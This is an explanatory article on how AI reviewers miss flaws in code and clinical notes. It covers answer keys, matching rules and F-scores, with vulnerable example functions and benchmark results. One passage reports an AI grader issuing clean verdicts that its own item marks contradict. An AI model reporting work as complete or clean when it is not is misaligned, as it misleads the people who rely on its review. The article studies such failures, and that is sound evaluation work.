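# Omission errors in AI review: missed flaws in code and other work, and how they differ from false claims

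## What an omission is and how it differs from a false claim

People now often use large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to check work as well as to write. Programmers ask them to look for security holes in code, and companies that sell medical note-taking software use them to look for mistakes in the notes. These are *review tasks*, in which a model examines work and reports what is wrong with it. The report may describe a flaw that does not exist, which is a *false claim*, or leave out a flaw that does exist, which is an *omission* (or a *miss*). The familiar complaint that language models make things up is about false claims. Omissions are harder to see because nothing in the report shows that a flaw was missed.

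The Python function below illustrates the definitions. It runs when a logged-in customer opens an invoice on a company's website.

```python
1  def get_invoice(db, user, invoice_id):
2      db.execute("INSERT INTO visits (user_id) VALUES (?)", [user.id])
3      query = "SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE id = '" + invoice_id + "'"
4      return db.execute(query).fetchone()
```

Line 2 records the visit, line 3 builds a database query using the invoice number in the customer's request, and line 4 runs the query and returns the invoice. The function has two *vulnerabilities*, meaning flaws that an attacker can use. The first is that line 3 pastes the invoice number straight into the query, so a customer who types a fragment of database code instead of a number can change what the query does. This attack is known as SQL injection. The second is that the function never checks whether `user` owns the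 invoice, so any customer can read any other customer's invoice by changing the number. Fixing line 3 would not prevent this.

Suppose a programmer asks a model for the vulnerabilities in this function, and the model reports SQL injection on line 3, through `invoice_id`, and on line 2, through `user.id`. The claim about line 3 is true, but the one about line 2 is false because the question mark there is a placeholder, and the database treats whatever fills it as plain data. The report does not mention the missing ownership check.

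Each entry is a *finding*: one reported flaw, with its place and explanation. The list of flaws against which someone scores the review is the *answer key*, also known as ground truth, and here it has two items, the injection on line 3 and the missing ownership check. An omission, put exactly, is a flaw within the scope of the review that no finding identifies. (A finding that points to the right line but explains the wrong flaw, a *misdiagnosis*, therefore leaves the real flaw missed.) Two rates summarize the result:

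- *recall* = flaws in the answer key that the review identified ÷ all flaws in the answer key = 1 ÷ 2 = 50%
- *precision* = true findings ÷ all findings = 1 ÷ 2 = 50%

Precision and recall are equal in this example only by coincidence. Removing the false finding would raise precision to 100%, and adding three more false findings instead would lower it to 20%, but recall would stay at 50% in both cases.

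### When leaving something out is an error

Every report leaves out nearly everything you could say about the work. The report on `get_invoice` doesn't mention that the function has no comments, or that line 3 fetches every column of the invoice when the web page may need only a few. Neither is an omission, because the programmer asked for vulnerabilities. If the programmer had asked only about SQL injection, the missing ownership check would have been out of scope too. And if other code already compares the owner with the customer before calling `get_invoice`, there is no flaw to miss. So the answer key depends on the request and the surrounding code, as well as on the four lines.

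A request can call for more than it literally asks for. In *Disentangling Prompt Element Level Risk Factors for Hallucinations and Omissions*, Ni, Qadir and colleagues (2026) studied answers to questions about mental health and counted an omission whenever an answer lacked something a person could reasonably expect, given the question. An answer to someone who wrote about self-harm therefore had an omission if it lacked crisis contacts, even if the person had not asked for them. By that standard, 13.2% of 2,075 answers from the model Llama 3.3 contained an omission, while 6.5% contained false or invented content. For questions about crisis and suicide, the figures were 36.2% and 4.3%.

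The missing thing must also matter enough to report, and people (and models) disagree about what does. For *First, do NOHARM*, a test of medical advice from language models, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) had doctors rate 4,249 possible actions across 100 consultation cases on a scale from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action counts as an error only if the action scored 7 or more. A score from 4 to 6 means the action's value is uncertain, and a model isn't penalized for leaving it out. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) faced the same question with AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note, because a concise note can properly leave out some of what the patient said. When two leading models graded how important the same details were, their agreement was 0.177 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.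 Agreement reached 0.662 with a written grading guide, but for a different pair of models and a different set of details, so the guide may not explain the whole difference.

The choice of standard can affect the results more than anything else. Fox and colleagues, who build commercial evaluation software, also audited notes from three commercial scribes. Changing only the standard raised the share of notes with a reportable error from 27.8% to 96.5%. Those figures cover all kinds of errors, but omissions are especially sensitive to the standard because identifying one requires deciding what should have been there.

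### How the two errors differ

A false claim appears in the text, where a reader can check it. Anyone who doubts the finding about line 2 can look at line 2, see the placeholder and delete the finding. The report never mentions the missing ownership check, so there is no sentence to doubt. Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, describe the same problem for a doctor who checks a scribe's draft. The doctor can spot a wrong statement by reading it but has to remember a missing one, possibly after seeing several more patients. They offer this as a likely explanation but did not test it. Two errors in the audit by Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025), *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, make it plausible. In a simulated diabetic emergency, the doctor observed that the patient was lethargic, a sign of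 an altered mental state. One scribe left the observation out, and another wrote that the patient was alert. Both notes lost the same fact, but only the second contains a wrong word that a doctor could notice on rereading.

Precision and recall also require different information. To work out the precision of the report on `get_invoice`, a programmer only has to compare each finding with the code. Recall has the total number of flaws in the code as its denominator, which the report doesn't include, and a programmer who already knew that number would hardly need the review. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), by Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, gives an example of a reader who did know what was missing. In the study, scientists judged a model's answers to questions about their own papers. One scientist judged an answer about how engineers had tested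 an array of microphones "accurate but incomplete" because it left out the main test. The scientist could see the omission because of knowledge from outside the answer.

Then there is the matter of who pays, and when. The false finding about line 2 costs the programmer a few minutes on the day of the review. The missed ownership check costs nothing that day. Its cost arrives when somebody starts reading other people's invoices, and it falls on customers who never saw the report. Kernberg, Gold and Mohan (2024), in *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings*, draw a similar contrast for clinical notes: omissions can lead to gaps in care, misdiagnosis or late treatment, whereas additions are not always harmful and may just make care less efficient. This is a tendency, not a law. A false claim that nobody checks can do its damage late as well, and in Anderson and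 colleagues' audit the only error that the graders rated as carrying a risk of death was mostly a false claim. The doctor had ordered immediate admission and an antibiotic for a patient with sepsis. According to the scribe's note, the doctor would *consider* admission and start antibiotics only after confirming an infection. (The note also left out the drug and the dose, so the two kinds of error can share a sentence.)

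The remaining difference, and the most important in practice, is that discarding findings can remove false claims but can't fix omissions. A common way to improve a review is to have a second person or model check the findings and discard those that fail. This removes the false finding about line 2 and raises precision from 50% to 100%. It doesn't help with the missed ownership problem, because no finding leads the checker to it. Filtering alone can leave recall unchanged or lower it (wrongly discarding the finding about line 3 takes it from 50% to zero), but it can't raise it. A checker who happens to notice the ownership problem is doing a new review rather than filtering the old one.

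High precision alone is therefore weak evidence of thoroughness. Among the single models that Wu and colleagues tested, OpenAI's o3 mini scored highest for restraint (69.3%), a form of precision that measures how well a model avoids advice of doubtful value. It also scored lowest for completeness (28.2%), the share of cases in which a model recommended every action whose omission would cause at least moderate harm.

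### Silence, "no vulnerabilities found" and "this code is secure"

Some reports are harder to classify as omissions or false claims. Suppose the model misses both flaws in `get_invoice`. It could return an *empty report*, with no findings or other text. It could also write "no vulnerabilities found" or "this code is secure".

The empty report contains two omissions. It makes no false claim because it makes no statements, though a reader may still infer something false from it. An open refusal to review the code would leave the same two flaws unreported, but the programmer would know that no review had taken place. Silence can be harmful even when it involves no false claim. Wu and colleagues included a control in their test that always offered reassurance and recommended nothing else. It made at least one severely harmful error in about one of every 3.5 cases, compared with one of every 4.5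 for the worst real model and one of every 11.5 for the best.

"No vulnerabilities found" is a statement about the review. If the model read the whole function and noticed no vulnerabilities, the statement is true, even though the function contains two and the model omitted both. The statement is false if the model noticed the injection but left it off the list, or if it never read line 3. A reader can't tell which of these happened by inspecting the code, and would have to know what the model did during the review.

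"This code is secure" is a statement about the code, and one vulnerability makes it false, so the report now contains a false claim as well as the two omissions. In practice, the reader has no quick way to check this claim because, unlike the finding about line 2, it doesn't identify a specific place to look. Finding one flaw would refute it, but confirming it requires knowing the full set of possible flaws, the same information needed to measure recall.

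An omission becomes a false claim when the report contains a statement that the missed flaw makes untrue. The statement doesn't have to be sweeping. If the model's original report had called the injection on line 3 "the only vulnerability", the word "only" would have made that a false claim.

The medical benchmark *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) scored answers to 60 clinical scenarios separately for harmful statements and harmful omissions, with Claude Opus 4.6 as one of the graders. For each answer, the grader marked six to eight critical actions as present, partly present or missing, then chose a label for why anything was missing. The label "none" meant that the answer had covered every critical action. Of 329 answers with that label, 98 had at least one action that the grader had marked as missing in the same evaluation. These false clean verdicts are unusually easy to check because the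 grader's own record contains the evidence against them.

Precision and recall do not distinguish the three reports on `get_invoice`. Each has a recall of 0 out of 2. Precision is undefined for all three because they contain no findings, and the untrue sentence "this code is secure" does not count as one. Someone who wants to catch false clean verdicts has to count them separately.

### How common omissions are among clinical errors

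The published counts of omissions come from medicine, but writing a note or advising on treatment is not quite a review task. The omissions there are missing facts or recommendations, so the percentages should not be applied to code.

Fox and colleagues cite three audits in which omissions made up between 54% and 86.3% of all errors in AI-written notes. The 54% is the figure for one of two commercial scribes that Biro and colleagues tested on scripts taken from 11 real consultations (33 of 61 errors). The share was 83% for the other scribe and 69% for the two combined (88 of 127). Anderson and colleagues found an average of 76.3% across five scribes. The 86.3% comes from Kernberg and colleagues, who used ChatGPT-4 rather than a commercial scribe. They gave it the transcripts of 14 simulated consultations with a one-line instruction, three times each. Anderson and colleagues reused those consultations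 and their lists of key facts, and the two papers share two authors, so the 76.3% and 86.3% figures are not independent. Scoring against such a list probably also raises the share of omissions, since every item on it is another chance to leave something out.

Omissions made up a smaller share of errors where doctors worked without a list. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, had doctors rate 356 drafts from their own visits, typically about four hours afterwards. Omissions were still the most frequent problem, but they accounted for only 64 of the 142 problems the doctors reported, or 45%. The doctors may have forgotten some of what was missing, or the lists in the other studies may include details that a practising doctor would happily leave out. Comparing the studies can't separate these two explanations. Omissions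 also aren't always the most common error. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a scribe that worked from video as well as sound made 46 errors in recording medication histories, and 36 of them were wrong entries.

The other widely quoted figure is 76.6%. Gringras cites it from Wu and colleagues as the share of omissions among "all clinical errors", but it is the share among *severely harmful* errors, across 31 models. Among harmful errors of every severity, omissions made up 50.2%. In a later version of the paper, Wu and colleagues add that their automatic grader was strict and often scored an action as missing when the answer had implied it without stating it. A more important caveat is their baseline, a program that picked actions at random from the same menus. Omissions made up 63.9% of its severe errors too, because of what was on the menus. The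 models exceeded that baseline by about 13 percentage points, roughly half their excess over an even split.

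## Scoring a review against known flaws

The answer key for `get_invoice` was easy to write because the function was made up to contain two vulnerabilities. Real software has no answer key. To measure recall, researchers need work with known flaws, and how they came to know those flaws affects which ones end up in the key. They can plant flaws, look up old changes that later turned out to be flawed, ask experts to label the work, or collect what other tools report.

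### Where answer keys come from

Planting flaws gives the most certainty, because the person who inserted a flaw knows what and where it is. Qodo's *AI code review benchmarks* describes testing code reviewers on 100 real changes into which the company injected 580 flaws. Qodo, itself a vendor, concedes that injected flaws may not match the ones developers naturally write.

How flaws are planted can also affect how hard the test is. In *From Verdict to Diagnosis*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) turned real security repairs into flawed *pull requests* (proposed changes to shared code). In 37 cases they reversed the repair, so the *diff* (the list of added and removed lines) showed the deletion of a security check. In seven others they left out one check and kept the rest of the repair, so no deleted line revealed the flaw. Their own AI reviewer, PRGuard, identified the flaw in all 37 reversed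 repairs but in only three of the seven with a missing check, on either of two models. Seven cases are too few for a precise rate, but a test made up of deleted checks would probably overstate how well a reviewer notices checks that nobody wrote.

Attempts to plant a flaw sometimes fail. Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a chosen fact from clinical notes, and only 71 of 126 attempts passed verification. In most of the failures, the fact still appeared elsewhere in the note, or the note no longer read naturally.

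Testing a reviewer on historical changes avoids the need to invent flaws. When developers fix a bug in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, they can add a "Fixes:" tag that names the earlier change responsible. That earlier change contained a real flaw when it was reviewed. Gushchin (2026), in *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)*, used 1,000 recent issues with these tags to test Sashiko, an AI reviewer that he and his colleagues had built. Running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Sashiko found 53% of the bugs.

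Gushchin points out that human reviewers had missed all of these bugs, but that follows from how he chose them, since each had reached the kernel and needed a later fix. The test therefore can't show whether Sashiko would catch the bugs that people do catch. The answer key also leaves out bugs that nobody has found yet. Gushchin considers some of the bugs in it, such as tricky build failures and performance problems, very hard or impossible to spot by reading code, so even an excellent reviewer would score below 100%.

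Experts can instead read the work and list its flaws. *RealVuln* (Pellew and Raza, 2026) provides a hand-labelled key for 26 Python applications that developers made vulnerable on purpose, for teaching and hacking competitions. The key lists 676 vulnerabilities and 120 traps, which are pieces of code that look dangerous but are safe. The flaws in such a key depend on what the labellers noticed and what they counted as a flaw. Pellew and Raza held teaching code to the standard of production code, so an interface without a login check counts as a flaw even if its developer left the check out on purpose. The applications are also public, and Pellew and Raza think the models they tested had probably seen some of them in training.

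The output of other tools can extend a key that people began. *AACR-Bench* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) started with 391 issues from human reviewers' comments on 200 pull requests. Six models then reviewed the same changes, and 80 software engineers checked their findings, which brought the key to 1,505 issues. The key is now much fuller, but the added issues are all ones that some model could find, and all five models later scored against the key had contributed issues to it. Both facts probably raise measured recall.

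Chen and colleagues' test is an extreme case of this problem. Their answer key includes 12 previously unknown vulnerabilities in production software that PRGuard had discovered while running on GPT-5.5. When tested on those flaws, the same setup found all 12. CodeRabbit, a widely used commercial reviewer that had no part in choosing them, found four. Chen and colleagues call PRGuard's figure selection-biased and report it only for context.

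### How SecPRBench tests reviewers on real changes

*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SecPRBench, a benchmark of historical changes that were checked unusually thoroughly. Its 265 cases come from nine widely used projects written in C, C++ and Rust, including the Firefox browser and the encryption library OpenSSL. Almost all are changes that introduced a vulnerability that the project's developers later repaired.

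Yang and colleagues start building each case from the repair, because a security advisory typically identifies the fix but not the change that caused the problem. An AI agent reads the public security record and the fix, writes a reference explanation of the flaw, and traces the affected code back to the change that introduced it. The researchers then combine the original change with the later repair to produce a *repaired companion*, which makes the same change without the vulnerability.

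Automatic tracing often picks the wrong change, so the next step is to test the result. Where possible, Yang and colleagues run one attack input, unaltered, on three versions of the program:

- the code before the change, where the attack must fail
- the code with the change, where it must succeed
- the code with both the change and the repair, where it must fail again

If the attack already works before the change, the change did not introduce the flaw. If it still works after the repair, the companion cannot serve as a control. Automated checks, mostly of this kind, settled 217 cases.

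People decided the other 48 cases, some of which involve failures that a replay doesn't reveal. In one from the font library FreeType, the program accesses memory outside the data it should be using, but spare memory around the data hides the error from the detection tool. Seven cases are deliberate exceptions to the pattern, because the reviewed change was itself a failed repair and the attack works both before and after it. In one, a developer of the database SQLite added a size check that allowed for 30 bytes where the code needed 46.

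The model under test receives the diff, the developer's description of the change and the rest of the code. It gets no project history and no web access, and nobody tells it that there is a flaw. It returns a list of findings, which may be empty.

Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, judges the review. It has the reference explanation, which the reviewer never sees. Before assessing the findings, it writes down three to six conditions that distinguish the flaw from similar ones nearby, such as what triggers it and which safeguard is missing. It then checks whether at least one finding meets them, and then whether the flaw is present in the code under review. The finding has to explain the root cause, but its wording and the exact line it cites don't matter.

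A case from Wasmtime, a program that runs WebAssembly code, shows what this excludes. A WebAssembly module can use several tables, some its own and some imported, and Wasmtime numbers them in two ways. A *module-level index* counts all the tables, while a *defined-table index* counts only the module's own. The change under review made the function that fills a table expect a defined-table index, but one caller, in a file the change didn't touch, still passed a module-level index.

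Suppose a module imports one table and defines two of its own. The two defined tables have module-level indexes 1 and 2, because the import is index 0, but their defined-table indexes are 0 and 1, because that numbering leaves out the import. To fill the first defined table, the caller passes its module-level index, 1. The function treats 1 as a defined-table index and fills the second defined table instead.

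A finding earns credit if it explains that the two sides number the tables differently and that the program therefore reaches the wrong one. It doesn't need to include a working attack. A finding that points to the same call but warns that the index may be out of bounds earns no credit. In the example above, the index 1 is within bounds, so the function would still fill the wrong table after a bounds check was added.

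### What SecPRBench found, and how far to trust it

Recall across the eight models ranged from 32.5% for MiniMax M3 to 78.1% for Grok 4.6. GPT-6 sol (76.2%), GLM 5.3 (74.7%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (74.0%) were close enough to Grok that the differences could be chance. Together, the eight models still missed 23 of the 265 flaws. These figures count a flaw as found wherever it appears in the report. Grok's first finding matched the known flaw in only 46% to 56% of cases, so a developer who read only that finding would have missed many more flaws. This figure is a range because the judge's explanation doesn't always show which finding earned the credit.

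The whole range depends on a model's judgment of free text, which Yang and colleagues checked in two ways. They had an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judge the same reports, and it agreed with the original judge, Opus, on 96.9% of 2,143 nonempty reports on the flawed changes. They also examined 50 verdicts themselves, with help from a language model. They agreed with both judges in all 25 cases sampled from the agreements. In 25 selected disagreements, they sided with Opus 21 times and with Sonnet four times.

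In those four, Opus had given too much credit, for example by supplying a step missing from a finding's explanation or by combining partial explanations from different findings. The sample of agreements is also small, and zero errors in 25 is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 11%. Two models from the same company may well also make the same mistakes.

One of the disagreements was over a flaw in the download tool curl, where turning off a setting failed to clear an old value that later requests used. A reviewer identified the missing reset but described the result as a memory error and cited a different function. Opus gave credit because the chain of cause and effect was right, while Sonnet gave none because the type of flaw and the location differed. Yang and colleagues agreed with Opus but didn't confirm the memory error, so a finding can match the key and still contain a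 false claim.

Opus 5.5 judged a comparison that included its own reports, but this conflict of interest seems to have done little harm. Replacing Sonnet 4.6 with Opus 5.5 as the judge changed seven verdicts on Opus's reports, four in its favour and three against. A related worry is that Claude Sonnet 5, which was also being compared, drafted most of the reference explanations, and Yang and colleagues did not check all of them by hand.

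The stated limits are mostly about scope. The flaws were all eventually found and disclosed, and they come from changes of at most 30 files and 2,000 lines in large systems projects. Undiscovered flaws may be different. Each model reviewed each change once, without a matched budget, and the score reflects both the model and the software that ran it. Of two setups built for security review, one raised recall and the other lowered it. Some of the security records may also have been in the models' training data. Comparing flaws repaired before and after a model's training cutoff showed no clear difference for any of the five models where the comparison was possible, but the margins of error were wide.

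SecPRBench also doesn't measure precision. No repaired companion received a positive verdict, but this doesn't show that the models raised no false alarms. The judge gives credit only if the flaw is present in the code, and a repaired companion no longer contains it. If a model described the repaired flaw as though it were still there, the verdict would also be negative.

### How the matching rule changes the score

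Requiring a reviewer to explain a flaw's root cause is demanding, and many tests use a looser standard. The loosest standard gives credit for calling a flawed change vulnerable, even if the reviewer's reason is wrong. Another gives credit for a finding in the right file or near the right line.

Yang and colleagues publish enough counts to rescore their eight models under all three rules. In the table below, the label column counts any report with at least one finding as a verdict of "vulnerable". The location column credits any finding in a file that contains the flaw, and assumes that every finding with a correct explanation was in such a file.

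| Model | Label | Location | Root cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 98.1% | 95.5% | 78.1% |
| GPT-6 sol | 94.7% | 90.9% | 76.2% |
| GLM 5.3 | 99.6% | 98.1% | 74.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.7% | 95.8% | 74.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97.0% | 90.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 84.5% | 79.6% | 55.8% |
| GPT-6 luna | 84.2% | 80.4% | 55.5% |
| MiniMax M3 | 80.0% | 74.0% | 32.5% |

Claude Sonnet 5 is about one point behind Grok 4.6 under the label rule and 19 points behind under the root-cause rule. The same MiniMax M3 reports are credited with catching four flaws in five under the label rule, but only one in three under the root-cause rule. The gap between the columns comes mostly from reports that name a neighbouring flaw in the right file.

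The repaired versions of the code are a good test of the location rule, because a sound rule should almost never credit a review with finding a flaw that is gone. Crediting any finding in the right file would count the flaw as found in 74.9% of the reviews of repaired code, averaged over the eight models, compared with about 88% for the flawed code. The rule therefore mostly measures how often reviews comment on the files in the diff.

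Matching on the type of flaw as well as its location helps, but can still credit false findings. Pellew and Raza match a finding to their key if it names the right file, an acceptable type of weakness and a line within 10 of the labelled range. Suppose a reviewer of `get_invoice` reports only the false SQL injection on line 2. The file and type are right, and line 2 is close enough to the real injection on line 3, so the rule would credit the reviewer with finding it. The report would score 100% precision even though its only finding is false. But a rule like this needs no judge, and anyone who runs it on the same reports gets the same score.

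Chen and colleagues compared the labels that CodeRabbit, a commercial product, gave to 31 flawed pull requests with its explanations. It blocked 24 but identified the actual vulnerability in only 16. The difference was largest for the 14 pull requests where the flaw was a missing check, of which it blocked nine and identified the flaw in three. PRGuard, running on DeepSeek v4-pro, also blocked nine of these and identified the flaw in all nine, though the people who built PRGuard also built the test. One production case closely resembles `get_invoice`. The software accepted an identifier from the user without checking that it belonged to the user's project, so one project could access another's data. A reviewer blocked the change because of an unrelated problem with how the browser displayed secrets. A developer who fixed only that problem and merged the change would have shipped the vulnerability.

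A strict rule, however, may reject good reports. If the reference explanation is too narrow, a reviewer who describes the same flaw from another angle gets no credit. Yang and colleagues list hard-to-satisfy criteria as one possible reason no model found those 23 flaws.

### When the answer key is incomplete or wrong

So far we have assumed that the key is complete. Suppose whoever wrote the key for `get_invoice` noticed the injection but not the missing ownership check. A reviewer who reports both flaws now has one match and one unmatched finding, for a precision of 50%, even though both findings are true. A reviewer who reports only the injection scores 100% on precision and recall, so the worse review ranks higher.

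The numbers in AACR-Bench suggest how much an incomplete answer key can lower a reviewer's measured precision. If a reviewer reported exactly the 1,505 issues in the final key but was scored against the 391 issues from human review alone, about three quarters of its correct findings would count as false, giving it a precision of 26%. The final key is also incomplete, since Zhang and colleagues say that a fully comprehensive one remains out of reach.

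A finding that matches no known flaw may be false, or it may be true and new. Pellew and Raza count every unmatched finding as false. Yang and colleagues do not, so they report no precision. Gushchin, who also gives no precision figure for Sashiko, writes that false positives are much harder to measure than missed bugs, and that a vetted collection of flawless changes would help. Any bug reported in those changes would be false by definition, but someone would first have to establish that the changes contain no flaws.

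A key can also be wrong about the flaws it does contain. Large collections of vulnerable code are often labelled automatically from past repairs, so unrelated code changed in the same repair may be labelled vulnerable too. Pellew and Raza cite a study that found that more than 40% of the entries in existing collections were mislabelled. They also cite a model that scored 68% on one such collection and 3% on a cleaned one.

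In medicine, for example, researchers usually test an AI scribe by comparing its note with one that a clinician wrote about the same consultation, which makes the clinician's note the answer key. Fox and colleagues checked 98 of these reference notes, from two public collections, against the consultation transcripts. All 98 contained at least one material discrepancy, with an average of 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. Among discrepancies of all grades in the first collection, 56% were missing facts. Others were outright errors or guesses recorded as certain, as when a doctor's "i think you've got a little contusion" became a definite diagnosis.

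The 100% figure depends partly on how strict the audit was. But Fox and colleagues graded 345 of the discrepancies in the first collection as critical, about six and a half per note, which is hard to explain as concise writing. Scored against these notes, a scribe would appear to have invented any of those missing facts that it correctly recorded, and it would not be penalized for omitting them.

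To fix this, they built a new key from the transcripts. They tested the method on consultations they had scripted themselves, where they already had a list of the facts, and it recovered 646 of 650. Code has no transcript, and the nearest equivalent is SecPRBench's attack input, which can prove that a flaw is real but not that the list of flaws is complete.

### Combining precision and recall into one score

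Rankings need a single number, and the usual choice is the *F-score*, which combines precision and recall:

F<sub>β</sub> = (1 + β²) × precision × recall ÷ (β² × precision + recall)

The value of β sets how much recall matters relative to precision. With β = 1 they count equally, which gives the common F1 score. The effect of larger values is easier to see when the same formula is written with counts:

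F<sub>β</sub> = (1 + β²) × true findings ÷ ((1 + β²) × true findings + β² × omissions + false findings)

An omission lowers the F1 score as much as a false finding does. It lowers the F3 score as much as nine false findings do, because F3 weights omissions by β², which is 9.

Two hypothetical reviewers check code with 90 known flaws. The cautious one has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.5, and the thorough one has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 0.9.

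| | Cautious reviewer | Thorough reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| True findings | 45 | 81 |
| False findings | 5 | 81 |
| Omissions | 45 | 9 |
| Precision | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Recall | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| F1 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| F3 | 0.52 | 0.83 |

The two reviewers get the same F1 score, although one misses 45 flaws and the other misses nine. The thorough reviewer scores far higher on F3, which gives little weight to its 81 false findings. Whether that ranking is fair depends on how much harm a missed flaw does and on who has to read the report.

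The same reversal happens with real reviewers. In AACR-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a precision of 39.9% and a recall of 10.1% when it worked as an agent that could explore the code. When it was given only the change and its description, it had a precision of 8.7% and a recall of 42.9%. The agent scores slightly higher on F1, at 0.16 against 0.14, but the simpler setup scores higher on F3, at 0.31 against 0.11.

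Pellew and Raza rank the 15 scanners in RealVuln by F3, arguing that an attacker needs only one missed flaw. Kolega.Dev comes first with 73.0 out of 100, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 51.7. Under F1, Sonnet leads with 60.9, and Kolega.Dev comes sixth with 52.4. Pellew and Raza make and sell Kolega.Dev. They disclose this, print the F1 scores next to the F3 scores, and have published their labels, the scanners' output and the scoring code. Even so, they wrote the labels and chose a formula that favors scanners like theirs, with high recall and many false findings.

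Their argument for weighting recall more heavily is reasonable, but it doesn't show why the weight should be nine. Kolega.Dev found 81% of the flaws in the key with a precision of 39%, and Sonnet found 50% with a precision of 79%. The two scanners tie when β is about 1.3, which makes one omission count as much as about 1.7 false findings. Kolega.Dev is the better choice for a team that gives omissions more weight than that, and Sonnet is better for a team that gives them less.

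## Why something missing is harder to notice than something wrong

Line 3 of `get_invoice` builds a query out of the customer's text, a pattern that a reviewer who knows about SQL injection can recognize. The function's other flaw, the missing ownership check, doesn't make any line look wrong. The code below, from a website's login page, has the same kind of flaw.

```python
1  def limit_logins(request):
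2      if recent_attempts(request.ip) >= 5:
3          raise TooManyRequests()
4
5  @app.post("/login")
6  def login(request):
7      return check_password(request.form["email"], request.form["password"])
```

The function `limit_logins` is a *rate limiter*, which blocks any address that has made five recent login attempts so that an attacker can't try thousands of passwords. It would work, but nothing calls it. `login` goes straight to the password check, so the attacker can keep guessing. The code only needs a call to `limit_logins(request)` before line 7. Every existing line is correct, and a hurried reviewer may even credit the code for having a limiter.

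AI coding agents, programs that use a model to write and edit code largely on their own, produce this flaw. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* describes a test in which the company DryRun Security had three agents each build two applications. Every codebase defined a rate limiter, but no agent connected it to the application. In the game they built, all three agents also wrote a login check for ordinary web requests but did not apply it to WebSocket connections, which keep a channel open between the player and the server.

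Missing ownership checks may account for a larger share of security flaws as software grows. The security company Theori built 28 applications with AI agents and scanned them. According to Help Net Security's *The AI code vulnerabilities that grow with your app*, flaws that let users reach data beyond their permissions made up 11% of findings in the small builds and 28% in a large rewritten application. SQL injection barely appeared. One large application is weak evidence for a trend, and Theori sells security scanning. But it makes sense that an agent can get a check right in one place and still miss it elsewhere when hundreds of *endpoints*, the addresses at which an application accepts requests, need the same check.

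The boundary between wrong and missing isn't sharp, since you could also describe the injection on line 3 as a missing placeholder. For a reviewer, the difference is whether the flaw leaves suspicious text to notice.

### Finding deleted lines

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models notice deletions under conditions that should make it easy. The model received a document and a copy with about 10% of the lines removed, and had to list the missing lines. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers, and diffs from pull requests. They were fairly short, and a simple program could solve the task perfectly.

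The 14 models did much worse than that. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both with extended reasoning, had the highest average F1 scores, at 71.2% and 69.6%. GPT-4.1 scored 49.3% and GPT-4o 42.0%. On the diffs, no model scored above 40%.

Three of the models also took a reversed version of the test, in which they had to find lines that the researchers had added to the poems and diffs. They scored about 99.5% on the poems and at least 86.2% on the diffs. Their scores for removed lines were about 57 percentage points lower on average. Some of that difference may be because the added lines came from *Harry Potter* and would stand out in a poem or a diff, while the removed lines were ordinary.

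Fu and colleagues suggest that the difficulty comes from *attention*, the mechanism that lets a transformer (the design behind most large language models) draw on the text it has received. The model computes a *query*, compares it with a *key* for each *token*, or fragment of text, and takes more information from the tokens whose keys match better. A query can match the keys of an added line, but a removed line has no tokens in the copy and therefore no keys there. To find the removed line, the model has to search the copy for each line of the original and detect that one search failed.

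Fu and colleagues tested this idea by putting a marker that read "missing line" in each gap. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average rose from 66.9% to 83.3%, GPT-4.1 mini's from 35.5% to 52.1%, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40.2% to 62.1%. The improvement fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. A marker gives the model's attention mechanism something to match, but it also shows where the gaps are and how many there are, which would help any reader. They present the explanation as an initial hypothesis and call for studies of what happens inside the models.

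Models also tended to do worse when fewer lines were missing, at least in the poems and number sequences. That is discouraging for code review, where the reviewer may be looking for one missing check in thousands of lines. Extended reasoning raised scores by only 7.9% and used about 8,000 extra tokens per document.

These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. The task is also easier than a real review in one respect, because a programmer who asks for a review of `get_invoice` has no second copy that contains the ownership check.

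### Model judges and clinical notes

The 2026 study by Fox and colleagues is closer to a real review. After finding that clinicians' reference notes made a poor answer key, they built their own test for *judges*, models that look for problems in a note by reading it alongside the consultation transcript it was written from. The judge has the full transcript but no complete note to compare with.

The test consists of 500 pairs of notes. Each pair has a clean note and a copy with one planted error. In 298 pairs the copy lacks a fact, and in the other 202 it contains an added or altered one. Fox and colleagues tried eight judge designs, covering every combination of three choices:

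- whether the judge checks only that the transcript supports the note, or also checks for anything important that is missing
- whether it answers yes or no, or gives a score from 0 to 10
- whether it judges the note once, or eight times with the answers combined

All eight used the same GPT-family model, without extended reasoning.

The main measure, *paired discrimination*, is the share of pairs in which the judge rates the flawed note below the clean version, with ties counting as half. If a judge rates the flawed note lower in 40 of 100 pairs, higher in 10 and the same in 50, its paired discrimination is 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65. Guessing would give 0.50.

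On 495 of the pairs, the eight designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. Even the four designs that included an instruction to look for omissions scored only 0.54 to 0.63 on them. When Fox and colleagues gave two of the designs to Gemini 3.1 Pro, it scored 0.95 and 0.96 for added or altered content, and 0.55 and 0.68 for omissions.

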